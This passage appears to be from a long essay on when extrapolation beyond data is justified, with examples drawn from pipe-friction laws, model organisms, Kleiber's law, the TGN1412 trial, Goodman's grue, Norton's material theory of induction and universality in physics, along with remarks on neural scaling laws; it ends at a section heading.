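Pushing fluid through a pipe takes a pressure drop of fρU²/(2D) per metre, where f is the friction factor. For the water pipe above, that is about 90 pascals. In smooth flow, the exact solution gives f = 64/Re. In turbulent flow, f still depends only on Re as long as the pipe's walls are smooth, so the same curve should apply to water, oil and gas.

Heinrich Blasius, a student of the German engineer Ludwig Prandtl, looked for that curve in experiments by Augustus Saph and Ernst Schoder. Rott (1990) describes his work as the first devoted entirely to extracting such a function of the Reynolds number from measurements. Blasius's law, published in 1913, is a power law:

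f = 0.316 Re^(−1/4)

Prandtl later proposed a logarithmic formula:

1/√f = 2 log₁₀(Re√f) − 0.8

Because f appears on both sides, the user starts with a guess, calculates a better value from it and repeats until the value barely changes. The constants 2 and 0.8 came from a fit to measurements Johann Nikuradse published in 1932, covering Re = 3,100 to 3.2 million.

At Re = 100,000, Blasius's law gives a friction factor of 0.0178 and Prandtl's gives 0.0180. The difference is about 1 per cent, roughly the accuracy of a good modern measurement, so engineers could not have used measurements near this Reynolds number to tell which law was right. At Re = 10 million the laws give 0.0056 and 0.0081, and an engineer using Prandtl's would install pumps 44 per cent more powerful than one using Blasius's.

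### The Princeton Superpipe

Friction at Reynolds numbers of tens of millions is impossible to test with ordinary air in a narrow pipe. To reach a Reynolds number of 35 million in a pipe 129 millimetres wide, the air would have to move at about 4 kilometres per second, roughly twelve times the speed of sound. Princeton University's Superpipe, built in the 1990s, instead used air at up to 187 times atmospheric pressure. Zagarola, Perry and Smits (1997), in *Log laws or power laws*, explain that this reduced the kinematic viscosity more than a hundredfold. The experimenters measured pressure at 20 points along the pipe and moved a thin probe across it to record the speed at 52 positions. They covered Reynolds numbers from 31,000 to 35 million in a single apparatus.

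McKeon, Zagarola and Smits (2005), in *A new friction factor relationship for fully developed pipe flow*, found that the data up to 98,000 lay within 1.4 per cent of Blasius's law, and that the gap then widened. Prandtl's law held to the same accuracy up to 410,000. Above that it gave too little friction, by 2 per cent at 1.8 million and 3 per cent at 4 million. They kept Prandtl's form and changed the constants:

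1/√f = 1.930 log₁₀(Re√f) − 0.537

| Reynolds number | Blasius | Prandtl | Superpipe fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0178 | 0.0180 | 0.0181 |
| 1 million | 0.0100 | 0.0116 | 0.0119 |
| 10 million | 0.0056 | 0.0081 | 0.0083 |

At a Reynolds number (Re) of 10 million, Blasius's law is about 32 per cent too low. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, but the real friction curve bends. Friction falls roughly as Re^(−0.23) between 10,000 and 100,000. The exponent is about −0.18 between 100,000 and 1 million, and about −0.15 between 1 million and 10 million. Blasius's exponent of −0.25 described the part of the curve he had well. Neural scaling laws are mostly fitted power laws too, and a gentle bend would be just as hard to see in a short range of data.

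The comparison is a little unfair to Blasius, because a Reynolds number of 10 million is two orders of magnitude beyond the range where his law works and only half an order beyond Nikuradse's data. A fairer test is to fit the logarithmic form to Blasius's curve alone, matching it at Reynolds numbers of 10,000 and 100,000. The resulting formula stays within about 2 per cent of Blasius's law between those points. Extended to 10 million, it gives a friction factor of 0.0077, which is 7 per cent too low. So most of the improvement comes from the form of the law, and the rest from Nikuradse's extra data.

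The constants have been harder to settle. In 1998, Zagarola and Smits published values of 1.884 and 0.331 from the same pipe, but better corrections for the pressure and speed probes later changed them. McKeon and colleagues tested their own constants by repeating the fit on many different parts of the data. The fitted values agreed only for Reynolds numbers between about 300,000 and 18 million. Above that range they drifted, probably because the pressure correction was an extrapolation.

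Other experiments disagree by similar amounts. *Direct numerical simulation of turbulent pipe flow up to Reτ = 5200* (Yao, Rezaeiravesh and colleagues, 2022) cites measurements from 2015 that put friction at high Reynolds numbers about 3 per cent below Prandtl's law, whereas the Superpipe measurements had put it above. The paper's own simulation can't settle the disagreement because it only reaches a Reynolds number of about 240,000. A 6 per cent disagreement doesn't make Blasius's law accurate at high Reynolds numbers, but it does limit how far anyone should trust the third decimal place of 1.930.

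### What the logarithmic law assumes

Prandtl's formula rests on an argument about the flow near the wall. The argument uses two lengths, the pipe's radius and the viscous length, ν/u*, where u* is a speed calculated from the drag on the wall. Viscosity controls the motion only within a few dozen viscous lengths of the wall. In the 10-centimetre water pipe, the viscous length is about 0.02 millimetres, so the radius is about 2,400 times the viscous length. At Re = 10 million, the ratio is about 160,000.

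Prandtl and Theodore von Kármán assumed that, at distances from the wall well between these two lengths, neither of them affects how fast the speed changes. The change in speed with distance y can then depend only on u* and y, and there is only one way to combine them that has the right units:

dU/dy = u*/(κy)

Here U is the local average speed. Adding up these changes gives a speed that rises with the logarithm of y, and averaging it across the pipe gives Prandtl's friction formula. The value of κ, the von Kármán constant, can't be derived from this argument and has to be measured. Prandtl's factor of 2 corresponds to κ = 0.407, and the Superpipe's factor of 1.930 to κ = 0.422.

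As the Reynolds number rises, the two lengths differ more in size and the assumption should become more accurate. This gave a reason to expect the logarithmic law to hold at higher Reynolds numbers, whereas Blasius had no such reason to expect his exponent to stay at −1/4.

But nobody derived the assumption from the Navier–Stokes equations, and it could be false. Barenblatt and Goldenfeld, in *Does Fully-Developed Turbulence Exist?* (1995), call it a "strong assumption of complete similarity". Viscosity might keep a small influence at every distance from the wall, however high the Reynolds number.

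### Barenblatt's power law

In 1993 the Russian mathematician Grigory Barenblatt proposed a power law whose exponent changes with the Reynolds number:

U/u* = (ln Re/√3 + 5/2) (yu*/ν)^(3/(2 ln Re))

The exponent in Barenblatt's formula is 1/7 at a Reynolds number of about 36,000. A speed profile with that exponent leads to Blasius's friction law, so the formula explains why Blasius's law worked in the range where he had data. At a Reynolds number of 10 million, the exponent falls to 0.093. In 1996, Barenblatt's colleague Alexandre Chorin said of the logarithmic law that "generations of engineers who learned the law will have to abandon it".

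Switching from Prandtl's formula to Barenblatt's would change friction predictions little. Barenblatt's formula gives a friction factor f of 0.0183 at a Reynolds number of 100,000 and 0.0081 at 10 million, close to Prandtl's values. Supporters of the two formulas have mostly argued about the speed profile inside the pipe.

Zagarola and colleagues compared the formula with 26 Superpipe profiles. It fitted poorly at the highest Reynolds numbers with Barenblatt's constants, which came from Nikuradse's data. They then fitted new constants, but the formula was still off by 1 to 2.2 per cent at many points, although the measurements were accurate to 0.57 per cent. These errors also followed a regular pattern, which random error would not produce. The logarithmic law matched the data to about the accuracy of the measurements, but only in a band away from the wall. Closer to the wall, a power law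 with a fixed exponent fitted better.

In *Turbulent flows at very large Reynolds numbers*, Barenblatt, Chorin and Prostokishin (2014) argued that the same profiles confirmed their law. They pointed out that the Superpipe curves separate according to Reynolds number, and that experimenters had reported values from 0.3 to 0.45 for κ, which was meant to be universal. They also kept their three constants fixed, which is an advantage over a formula that needs refitting. Their main graph is less persuasive, because the errors that Zagarola and colleagues reported would be hard to see on it. It plots a transformed speed on an axis that runs to about 9, and an error of 2 per cent at Re = 10 million moves a point by only 0.2.

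Estimates of κ still differ. Heinz (2024), in *The universality of the law of the wall*, argues for a universal value of 0.40, while the simulations of Pirozzoli (2024), in *On the streamwise velocity variance in the near-wall region of turbulent flows*, support 0.38. Nagib, Lazzarini and colleagues (2025), in *High Reynolds number trends of centerline mean velocity and normal stress*, found 0.44 along the centre of a pipe 111 metres long. They also traced a rise in the Superpipe's turbulence readings to electronic noise. Some of the variation in κ probably comes from differences in method and from flows that had not yet reached the regime where the logarithmic law applies.

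Dubrulle concludes in *Log at first sight* (2024) that the data rule out Blasius's fixed exponent but not a slowly changing one. To show this, she fitted her own power law, f = 17.73 Re^(−α), where α = 1.6405/(1 + 0.35 log₁₀ Re). At high Reynolds numbers it matches the Superpipe data at least as well as the logarithmic formula does. Both give a friction factor of 0.0083 at a Reynolds number of 10 million. At a billion, hers gives 0.0049 and the logarithmic formula gives 0.0047, and at a trillion they give 0.0029 and 0.0025 respectively. If the Reynolds number could rise without limit, the friction factor would fall to zero under the logarithmic formula but level off near 0.0004 under hers.

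To separate the two formulas at a Reynolds number of a billion, an experiment would have to measure friction to better than 4 per cent and use an extraordinarily smooth pipe. The layer of fluid that viscosity controls becomes thinner as the Reynolds number rises. Once it is thinner than the bumps on the wall, the pipe behaves as a rough one and neither formula applies. McKeon and colleagues cite an estimate that the Superpipe's polished wall would begin to count as rough at a Reynolds number of about 27 million.

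## Biology: findings carried from bacteria and mice to humans

Biologists have few exact laws and no counterpart to the Navier–Stokes equations. They usually study a model organism, a species that is easy to keep and breed, and then argue that their findings hold for other species. Some findings from bacteria have held in humans, while some from monkeys have not.

### The phage group and the lac operon

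In the 1940s Max Delbrück, Salvador Luria and Alfred Hershey led the phage group, an informal network of researchers who studied bacteriophages, or phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage is little more than DNA in a protein coat, and some biologists doubted that anything so simple could reveal much about animals.

In 1952 Hershey and Martha Chase labelled the protein of some phages with radioactive sulphur and the DNA of others with radioactive phosphorus. They let the phages infect bacteria and then used a blender to shake off the empty coats. Most of the phosphorus had entered the bacteria and most of the sulphur had not, which suggested that DNA carries the instructions for making new phages. Human genes are also made of DNA. In 1961 Francis Crick, Sydney Brenner and colleagues used phage mutants to show that cells read DNA in groups of three letters. These triplets have almost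 exactly the same meanings in human cells, and since 1978 scientists have used bacteria to make human insulin from DNA that encodes it.

Restriction enzymes, another discovery that grew out of phage research, carried over to humans only as a tool. Bacteria use them to cut up the DNA of invading phages. Human cells don't have this defence, but the enzymes cut human DNA in a test tube just as well, and genetic engineering began with them.

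François Jacob and Jacques Monod worked in Paris on the bacterium *E. coli*, which makes the enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present. From mutants that had lost this control, they worked out that a repressor binds to the operator, a stretch of DNA next to the genes, and stops the cell from reading them. The repressor comes off the DNA when lactose arrives. They named the cluster of genes controlled this way the lac operon. According to The Scientist's *The lac Operon*, Jacob noticed that similar repression seemed to control the production of phages inside bacteria.

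Monod used to say that whatever is true of *E. coli* is true of the elephant. He was right about gene regulation in outline, since human cells also make proteins that bind to DNA and turn genes up or down, but many details differ. Operons are rare in animals, and most human genes have their own regulatory sequences, some hundreds of thousands of base pairs away. Human DNA also winds tightly around proteins that keep many genes inactive until other proteins loosen it. The repressor model was incomplete even for the lac operon. *Figure 1 Theory Meets Figure 2 Experiments* (2018) points out that this operon also has an activator.

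### Steinhardt's argument and two objections

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt used these cases in a 2022 essay to support his forecasts about neural networks. He argued that empirical findings often generalize across large qualitative changes. *E. coli* has one cell and a human has about 30 trillion, yet most of the essential findings about bacterial genes also held in humans. He thinks some mechanism always makes a finding generalize, but that people often recognize it only in hindsight.

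One objection is that all known life has a common ancestor, from which bacteria and humans inherited the same genetic code, while neural networks have no such ancestry. Steinhardt had some sympathy with this objection, but replied that it makes the phage group's success look more predictable than it was. He also pointed out that common ancestry doesn't guarantee that organisms work the same way. Gene regulation works somewhat differently in bacteria and humans, and some bacteria and viruses have circular genomes, but the main findings held despite these differences.

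His reply shows that shared ancestry is not enough to make findings hold in humans, but not that it is unnecessary. Crick suggested in 1968 that the genetic code has hardly changed because any change would alter a great many proteins and almost certainly be fatal. A change to one gene's switch does much less damage, so switches could diverge. Ancestry and this constraint together explain both what carried over to humans and what did not. Anyone extrapolating from one neural network to another would need some other reason of this kind, and would need to know it before making the forecast.

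A second objection, from a commenter on the essay, is that the phage group had a good idea of what it was looking for. Its members wanted to explain heredity, which biologists already knew a lot about in humans. The commenter imagined aliens with a completely different biology who study *E. coli* to predict what the intelligent beings on Earth are like, having never met them. The aliens might conclude that humans reproduce by splitting in two and navigate mainly by sensing chemicals.

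The aliens would get some things right, including DNA and the genetic code, but they would not be able to tell which of their conclusions were correct. The phage group had independent evidence of a common mechanism, because by the 1940s breeding experiments and family records had shown that peas, flies and humans inherit many traits by the same rules. Generalizing from bacteria to humans was therefore a smaller step than the difference between one cell and 30 trillion suggests.

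### Kleiber's law

Biology does have some numerical regularities, and one of the best known concerns metabolic rate, the energy an animal uses per second. In 1932 Max Kleiber, who worked on farm animals in California, compared the resting metabolic rates of animals from a dove to a steer. He had 13 data points across four orders of magnitude in mass, according to Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems*. The best fit was a power law with an exponent of 0.74, which he later rounded:

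B ∝ M^(3/4)

Here B is the metabolic rate and M is the body mass. An animal ten times heavier than another uses about 5.6 times as much energy. Physiologists had previously expected an exponent of 2/3, which gives 4.6 times as much, because body heat escapes through the skin and surface area grows as M^(2/3). Kleiber preferred 3/4 to the more exact 0.734 partly because it was easier to calculate on a slide rule.

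Like Blasius's law for pipes, Kleiber's law is empirical and fits less well over a wider range. Ilker and colleagues give exponents of 0.73 for mammals, 0.66 for birds and 0.66 for mammals lighter than 10 kilograms. From bacteria to whales, metabolic rate rises roughly in proportion to mass, with an exponent close to 1. Over twenty orders of magnitude in mass, using Kleiber's exponent of 3/4 instead of 1 would put the metabolic rate off by five orders of magnitude. The data for mammals also seem to curve on logarithmic axes. *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* (2014) notes that this curvature could explain why researchers found different exponents in different ranges of mass.

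In 1997 Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist proposed a derivation of the 3/4 exponent. They treated the blood vessels as a network in which each vessel splits into n smaller ones, from the aorta down to the capillaries. They assumed that capillaries are the same in every mammal, so that metabolic rate is proportional to the number of capillaries, N. The branches have to reach every part of the body, which makes each vessel n^(1/3) times as long as each of its branches. In the larger vessels, the branches together have the same cross-sectional area as the vessel they came from, which keeps the pulse from reflecting towards the heart.

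Each level of the network therefore holds n^(1/3) times as much blood as the level below it. These factors multiply to N^(1/3) from the capillaries up to the aorta, so the total volume of blood grows as N × N^(1/3), or N^(4/3). Blood volume is proportional to body mass, M, so M grows as B^(4/3), and B grows as M^(3/4).

This derivation reproduced an exponent that biologists had already known for decades, and other assumptions lead to the same value. In 1973 Thomas McMahon had derived 3/4 from how thick a body must be to avoid buckling under its own weight, so the exponent alone isn't enough to tell which derivation is right.

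Savage, Deeds and Fontana (2008), in *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory*, found a stricter test. In the smallest vessels friction matters more than the pulse, and the model makes the total cross-section grow at each branching, so that every level holds the same amount of blood. This adds a second term:

M = aB^(4/3) + bB

where a and b are roughly constant. The second term matters most in small animals, and the exponent is exactly 3/4 only for an infinitely large one. For the real range of mammals, they calculated an exponent of 0.81. The model also implies that the exponent is closer to 1 for small mammals than for large ones, whereas in the data it is lower for small mammals. General relativity passed a comparable test with the double pulsar, where the higher-order terms matched the observations too. The correction in the blood-vessel model bends the curve the wrong way.

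Kleiber's law also holds in animals without blood vessels, to which this derivation can't apply. Planarian flatworms follow the 3/4 law almost perfectly over six orders of magnitude in mass. Ilker and colleagues connect this to energy stores. Larger worms keep more fat and glycogen in each cell, which adds mass while the energy used per cell stays about the same. Theorists are still revising the network derivation for other animals. *The Dynamic Origin of Kleiber's Law* (2026) takes the proportionality between blood volume and body mass as a measured fact instead of deriving it from the shape of the vessels.

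### From animal experiments to patients

Medical researchers routinely extrapolate between species, and others have counted how often they succeed. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) covered 367 therapies from 122 reviews. Among those first tested in animals at least ten years earlier, 50 per cent had reached a human study, 40 per cent a randomized trial and 5 per cent regulatory approval.

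They also report 86 per cent "concordance" between positive results in animals and in humans. This is a ratio of success rates, not the share of therapies for which the two agreed. For 62 therapies with at least five animal studies each, they estimated that human studies were positive 86 per cent as often as animal studies. In randomized trials, the most reliable kind of human study, 50 per cent of results were positive, compared with 79 per cent in animals.

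In *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026), Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues traced what became of 1,257 studies of acute injuries in rodents and rabbits, published between 1990 and 2010. A fifth of them led to human trials. Of the 83 drugs with enough clinical data to classify, three (3.6 per cent) won approval as new drugs for the use tested in animals, and 15 definitively failed. Another 29 won approval for a different use, which doesn't show that the animal experiments had predicted anything.

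Factors other than differences between species can also lower these rates. A company can abandon a drug for lack of money, and some of the original results may have been wrong even about the animals. Entwistle and colleagues could confirm proper randomization in only 18 per cent of the studies, and blinded assessment of the results in 34 per cent. The animals were also often in a different condition from the patients. Ineichen and colleagues note that researchers frequently tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, while the typical stroke patient is old and has several other illnesses.

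The record is better for harmful effects, though uneven. *Six decades of evidence* cites an analysis in which animal tests picked up 71 per cent of the toxic effects seen in humans, but rodents alone picked up only 43 per cent. *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (Liu and Fan, 2026) reports another analysis, of 182 drugs. Drugs that were toxic in animals were also toxic in humans 43 per cent of the time, and drugs that were not toxic in animals were safe in humans 86 per cent of the time. The most notorious exception of recent decades is the antibody TGN1412.

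### The TGN1412 trial

The antibody TGN1412 was meant to treat autoimmune diseases and leukaemia by stimulating T cells, a type of white blood cell. It bound to CD28, a receptor on these cells, and could activate them without the second signal they normally need. Waibler, Sender and colleagues (2008) explain in *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* that in rodents, antibodies of this kind mainly make regulatory T cells multiply, and these cells restrain the immune system.

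Monkeys tolerated the drug TGN1412 at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. In March 2006, doctors in London gave six healthy volunteers 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a dose 500 times smaller. Within minutes the volunteers began to react as their T cells released large amounts of inflammatory proteins, known as a cytokine storm. All six went into intensive care with multiple organ failure. They survived, some with permanent injuries (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*).

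The developers had a good reason to rely on monkeys. The outer part of CD28 is identical in humans and macaques, so the antibody binds to both equally well. But human effector memory T cells, which react quickly to infections the body has met before, carry CD28. Ehret, Torelli and colleagues (2017), in *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, explain that the same cells in macaques do not, and that nobody knew this in 2006. Tests in laboratory mice missed the danger because the mice live in such clean conditions that they had not developed these memory cells. This may not be the whole explanation, because *Living in LALA land?* notes that the antibody's stem also had to engage other receptors before it could activate the T cells.

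The trial's dose was almost three orders of magnitude below the highest dose that had been safe in monkeys. But the outcome depended on which cells carried the receptor, and nobody had compared that between monkeys and humans.

### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers who test a drug on monkeys to learn how it works in humans need to know that the two species are alike in the ways that affect the result. But to find that out, they seem to need to know already how the drug works in humans, which would make the monkeys unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. Trott suggests in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that many of the difficulties in research on large language models also concern the limits of extrapolation.

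Researchers can disagree about how similar mice and humans are even when they have data from both. In 2013 one team compared gene activity in mice and in patients with severe inflammation, and concluded that mice "poorly" mimic the human response. A second team analysed the same data and concluded that mice "greatly" mimic it. Ehret and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how each team selected and compared the genes.

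Steel's solution is a method called comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out each step of the mechanism in the model organism. They then use existing knowledge of the two species to identify the steps that are likely to differ, and compare only those. They can often skip the early steps, because a difference there that affects the outcome should also show up in later ones. According to *Models and mechanisms*, any such method must work with only limited information about the human, even when the animal and the human differ in relevant ways.

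One of Steel's examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that grows on nuts and grain. It causes liver cancer in rats but has little effect on mice. In both animals the liver turns aflatoxin into a compound that damages DNA, but mice neutralize this compound much faster. Researchers could study these steps in human liver cells without exposing anyone to the poison, and they found that human cells process it more like rat cells do. This gave toxicologists grounds to expect cancer in people too.

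Steel's method can also correct mistaken predictions based on how closely two species are related. In the 1970s the biochemist Akira Endo found that compactin, the first statin, blocked an enzyme that the body uses to make cholesterol. Compactin lowered cholesterol in hens but not in rats, because rats responded by making more of the enzyme. Statins later worked in humans, even though humans are much more closely related to rats than to hens. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, which uses statins as a case study, concludes that an extrapolation is more reliable the more directly researchers can show that the mechanisms in the two species are similar.

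The method still depends on a good guess about where the species differ. TGN1412's developers compared one part of the mechanism, the receptor, and found a match. Toxicologists know to check liver enzymes because many earlier drugs and poisons have shown that these vary between species. TGN1412 acted in such an unusual way that its developers had far fewer earlier cases to learn from.

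## What justifies a long extrapolation

Blasius's friction law fitted his measurements well, and TGN1412 was safe in monkeys. Extrapolating from these results failed in both cases, though nothing in the data counted against it. Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune also went beyond his data, but it succeeded. If some extrapolations were reasonable before anyone checked them, something other than a good fit must have justified them.

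### Grue

In the 1950s, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a colour word to show how little a good fit to the evidence establishes. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, say 1 January 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined on or after that date.

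The date in the definition of "grue" isn't enough to rule the word out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains. Its counterpart, "bleen", means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "green" is the word whose definition needs a date, because it means grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Goodman favored "green" because people have used it in many more past predictions. This describes how people choose their words, but it doesn't explain why the choice should keep working.

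The same problem arises with numbers. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton asks what comes after 1, 3, 5, 7. The next number is 9 if these are the odd numbers, 11 if they are 1 followed by the odd primes, and 2 if they are the decimal digits of 359/2,645. The first two rules both imply the four known numbers with certainty, so by Bayes' theorem, seeing those numbers doesn't change the rules' relative probability. A researcher who has trained networks of four sizes and wants to predict the result for a fifth is in the same position, unless something besides the four results favours one curve.

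### Norton's answer

A chemist who finds that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C can safely conclude that all bismuth does, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally share their physical properties. The chemist can't generalize in the same way from a few samples of wax that melt at 91°C, because "wax" is a name for various mixtures. Both arguments have the same form, so their form can't explain why only the first is good. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, concludes that "all induction is local": facts about the subject matter justify each such inference, and each justification covers only a limited domain.

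His account also deals with emeralds. Their colour comes from traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal, and chemists know of no process that would change it on a particular date.

Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, objects that the chemist has to know the licensing fact already. "Samples of an element share their properties" is itself a generalization that somebody learned from samples, and that inference needed a general fact to license it too. Whoever made the first generalization had only observations and no such fact. Norton (2013), in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction*, replies that this objection wrongly assumes that knowledge is built up in layers. Scientists can adopt a hypothesis provisionally, use it, and find support for it later. In a mature science, he argues, the facts support one another like the stones of an arch.

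The reply works well for chemistry, but it depends on the science being mature. Deep learning is young, so a researcher who extrapolates from small networks to large ones may have few established facts to use. Norton's account also leaves open which kinds of fact can justify a very long extrapolation, and physicists have relied on several kinds.

### Symmetry

A symmetry is a change that leaves a law the same. Physicists assume that moving an experiment to another place or time is such a change, so they apply laws tested on Earth to distant stars.

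Norton's best example is Galileo's law of fall. In successive equal intervals of time, a falling body covers distances in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5 to 7. Galileo couldn't fix a precise unit of time, but he held that the ratios were the same whichever unit he used. If the unit doubles, the distances become 1 + 3, 5 + 7 and 9 + 11, or 4, 12 and 20, which are again in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5. The list of primes fails this test, because 1 + 3, 5 + 7 and 11 + 13 give 4, 12 and 24. Norton reports a proof that the only laws to pass have the form

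d(t) ∝ t^p − (t − 1)^p

where d(t) is the distance covered in interval number t. A single measured ratio then settles everything. If the body falls three times as far in the second interval as in the first, 2^p − 1 = 3, so p = 2 and the whole series of odd numbers follows.

Getting this much from one ratio depends entirely on the assumption that falling has no timescale of its own. In air it does have one. A skydiver's speed levels off at around 55 m/s, and dividing this by the acceleration of gravity gives a timescale of 5.6 seconds. Galileo's ratios hold for falls much shorter than this and fail for longer ones. Power laws in general describe processes with no built-in scale, so anyone who extrapolates one assumes that no such scale lies between the data and the prediction.

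Every successful extrapolation needs an invariance, something that stays the same between the old conditions and the new ones. Symmetry in place and time is not enough by itself. Newton's law of gravitation is the same at every place and time, but it failed to predict Mercury's orbit correctly because it is wrong for fast-moving bodies.

### Few adjustable constants

A formula with many adjustable constants can fit almost anything, including the random errors in the data. *Simplicity as a Surrogate*, a chapter of Norton's book, compares a straight line with an eighth-order polynomial, which has nine constants. The polynomial passes closer to the points only because it fits the random errors.

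Counting constants is a crude test, though. Blasius's and Prandtl's friction laws each have two. The curve y = sin(ax) has only one, yet with a large enough value of a it can pass arbitrarily close to almost any set of points between −1 and 1. The count also depends on the choice of variables. Norton generated data from the straight line y = x, for x between 0 and 0.9, and then replaced x with z = arcsin x, so the line became y = sin z. Polynomials in z with up to five constants fitted the data well but went wrong as soon as he extended them beyond it.

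A formula with many fitted constants can predict far ahead. American tide tables usually combine 37 regular rises and falls for each port, each with its own fitted height and timing. They work years in advance because the periods come from the motions of the Moon and the Sun. Having few constants still helps, especially when researchers test a theory against a new measurement, because there is less to adjust if the prediction is wrong.

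### Why physical laws need so few

*Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (Roberts, 2021) argues that physicists need few constants because interactions in the world are sparse. Without sparsity, every possible group of parts in a system could interact with its own strength. A system of N parts has about 2^N such groups, so a theory of 100 parts would need about 10³⁰ constants. Measuring them would take about as many experiments as anyone could ever perform on the system, so the theory would only list past results and could not predict new ones.

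| Restriction on 100 parts | Constants to measure |
|---|---|
| None | about 10³⁰ |
| At most four parts interact at once | about 4 million |
| Parts in a line interact only with their neighbours | about 100 |
| The strength is also the same everywhere | 1 |

Roberts calls this property sparsity, meaning that a theory describes far more experiments than it has constants. Once physicists have measured the electric charge, for example, they can predict almost any experiment with light and electrons. He also speculates that small, local observers could only make sense of a world like this.

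Roberts hopes to find something similar in neural networks. No learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over all logically possible problems, so networks that learn must be exploiting some structure in their data. But that structure need not be visible in the networks' parameters. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and Roberts thinks they are the wrong variables for understanding it. His argument is a good reason to look for better variables, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find them.

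The astronomer and machine-learning researcher Miles Cranmer, in *Relativity wasn't in the training set*, distrusts the idea of simplicity. He thinks scientists call a model simple when its parts have proved useful elsewhere. Addition, for example, is an abstract invention that feels simple because people use it for so many things. General relativity also came to seem simpler. Norton recalls that it was notoriously abstruse in 1919, but by 1973 its standard textbook praised it as having the simplest geometric foundation of any physical theory.

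Cranmer also has evidence from programs that search for formulas to fit data. The formulas fit new data best when the program is allowed to use operations common in the field. The dilogarithm function, for example, is common in particle physics but not in biology. He concedes that shorter formulas also do better, which usefulness alone doesn't obviously explain.

The two views are largely compatible. The difference between 10³⁰ constants and one doesn't depend on familiarity, so Cranmer's point about familiarity doesn't affect Roberts's count. It does help explain why scientists try certain formulas first. Cranmer expects familiar tools to keep working because all problems belong to the same universe with the same physics. That reason is weaker for a network trained on text. Power laws look natural to a physicist, but that is evidence about networks only if networks resemble the systems in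 which power laws have held.

### A mechanism that persists

Astronomers can fit a slowly turning ellipse to the orbit of almost any planet. *Simplicity as a Surrogate* points out that they treat such a fit as tentative until they know what is turning the ellipse. If Jupiter is responsible, they can calculate how the effect will change as Jupiter moves, which they could not do from the fitted curve alone.

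Researchers who know the mechanism behind a result can work out which changes in conditions ought to matter. That knowledge justifies an extrapolation only if every step of the mechanism still works in the new conditions and nothing new interferes. Checking this can require the same knowledge that the extrapolation was supposed to provide, a problem known as the extrapolator's circle. With the drug TGN1412, the extrapolation from monkeys to humans failed at a step that nobody had compared between the two species.

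Researchers can also extrapolate far without knowing the mechanism. Newton admitted that he did not know what caused gravity, yet Le Verrier used Newton's law to predict the position of Neptune.

### Universality and the renormalization group

Sometimes a system's large-scale behaviour hardly depends on its mechanism, so systems that differ in their details behave the same way. This is called universality. When water boils at increasing pressure, the difference in density between the liquid and the steam shrinks, and at 374°C it disappears. Just below that temperature, T_c, the difference shrinks roughly as (T_c − T)^0.33. Carbon dioxide has the same exponent near its own critical temperature of 31°C, and so do certain magnets as they lose their magnetism on heating.

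Physicists explain why different materials can behave alike on a large scale by coarse-graining, which means replacing small groups of parts with their averages. In a simple model of a magnet, each atom is a tiny magnet that points up or down. A physicist replaces every block of nine atoms with one larger magnet, pointing the way most of the nine do, and works out how strongly these larger magnets affect one another. The physicist then repeats the process with the new magnets. The renormalization group, which Kenneth Wilson developed in the early 1970s, is the mathematics of how the strengths of the interactions change from one round to the next. Some interactions grow stronger and others fade, so two materials that differ only in the interactions that fade will look the same on a large scale.

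The fading is easy to calculate for random numbers. Suppose we add numbers from a lopsided source, such as a loaded die, in pairs and rescale the sums to keep their spread the same. Each round divides the skewness, a standard measure of lopsidedness, by √2, so after ten rounds only 1/32 of it remains. Further rounds lead to the same bell curve from almost any source. The exceptions are sources that produce extreme values so often that their spread is infinite, and these lead to other curves.

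Universality alone can justify extrapolating to a fluid that nobody has tested, if there are grounds for placing the fluid in the same class. Universality covers only properties that survive coarse-graining, so the exponent carries over from water to carbon dioxide but the critical temperature does not. Roberts reports that some neural networks with different activation functions (the rule by which a neuron turns its input into an output) belong to the same class. He and his colleagues derived this from the equations. Finding the same exponent in a handful of networks would be weaker evidence, because it would not show where the class ends.

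### Knowing in advance where a theory fails

An effective theory comes with an estimate of its own error, as Newton's law of gravity has since general relativity in 1915. Roberts describes a counterpart for neural networks. A network with infinitely many neurons in every layer is much simpler to analyze, but it can't learn new internal features. For real networks he calculates corrections whose size depends on L/N, the number of layers divided by the number of neurons in each. With 10 layers of 1,000 neurons the ratio is 0.01, and with 100 such layers it is 0.1. Making a network ten times wider and ten times deeper leaves the ratio unchanged, so width alone doesn't determine how close a network is to the infinite case. As the ratio approaches 1, the approximation stops being reliable.

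Such an estimate covers only the errors that the theory's users can calculate. In the outer regions of galaxies, the relativistic correction to Newton's law is about one part in a million, yet the law fails there unless most of the mass is invisible. A small calculated error is therefore not enough to justify a long extrapolation, nor is it required, since Newton's law succeeded for two centuries without such an estimate.

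### Deutsch on reach

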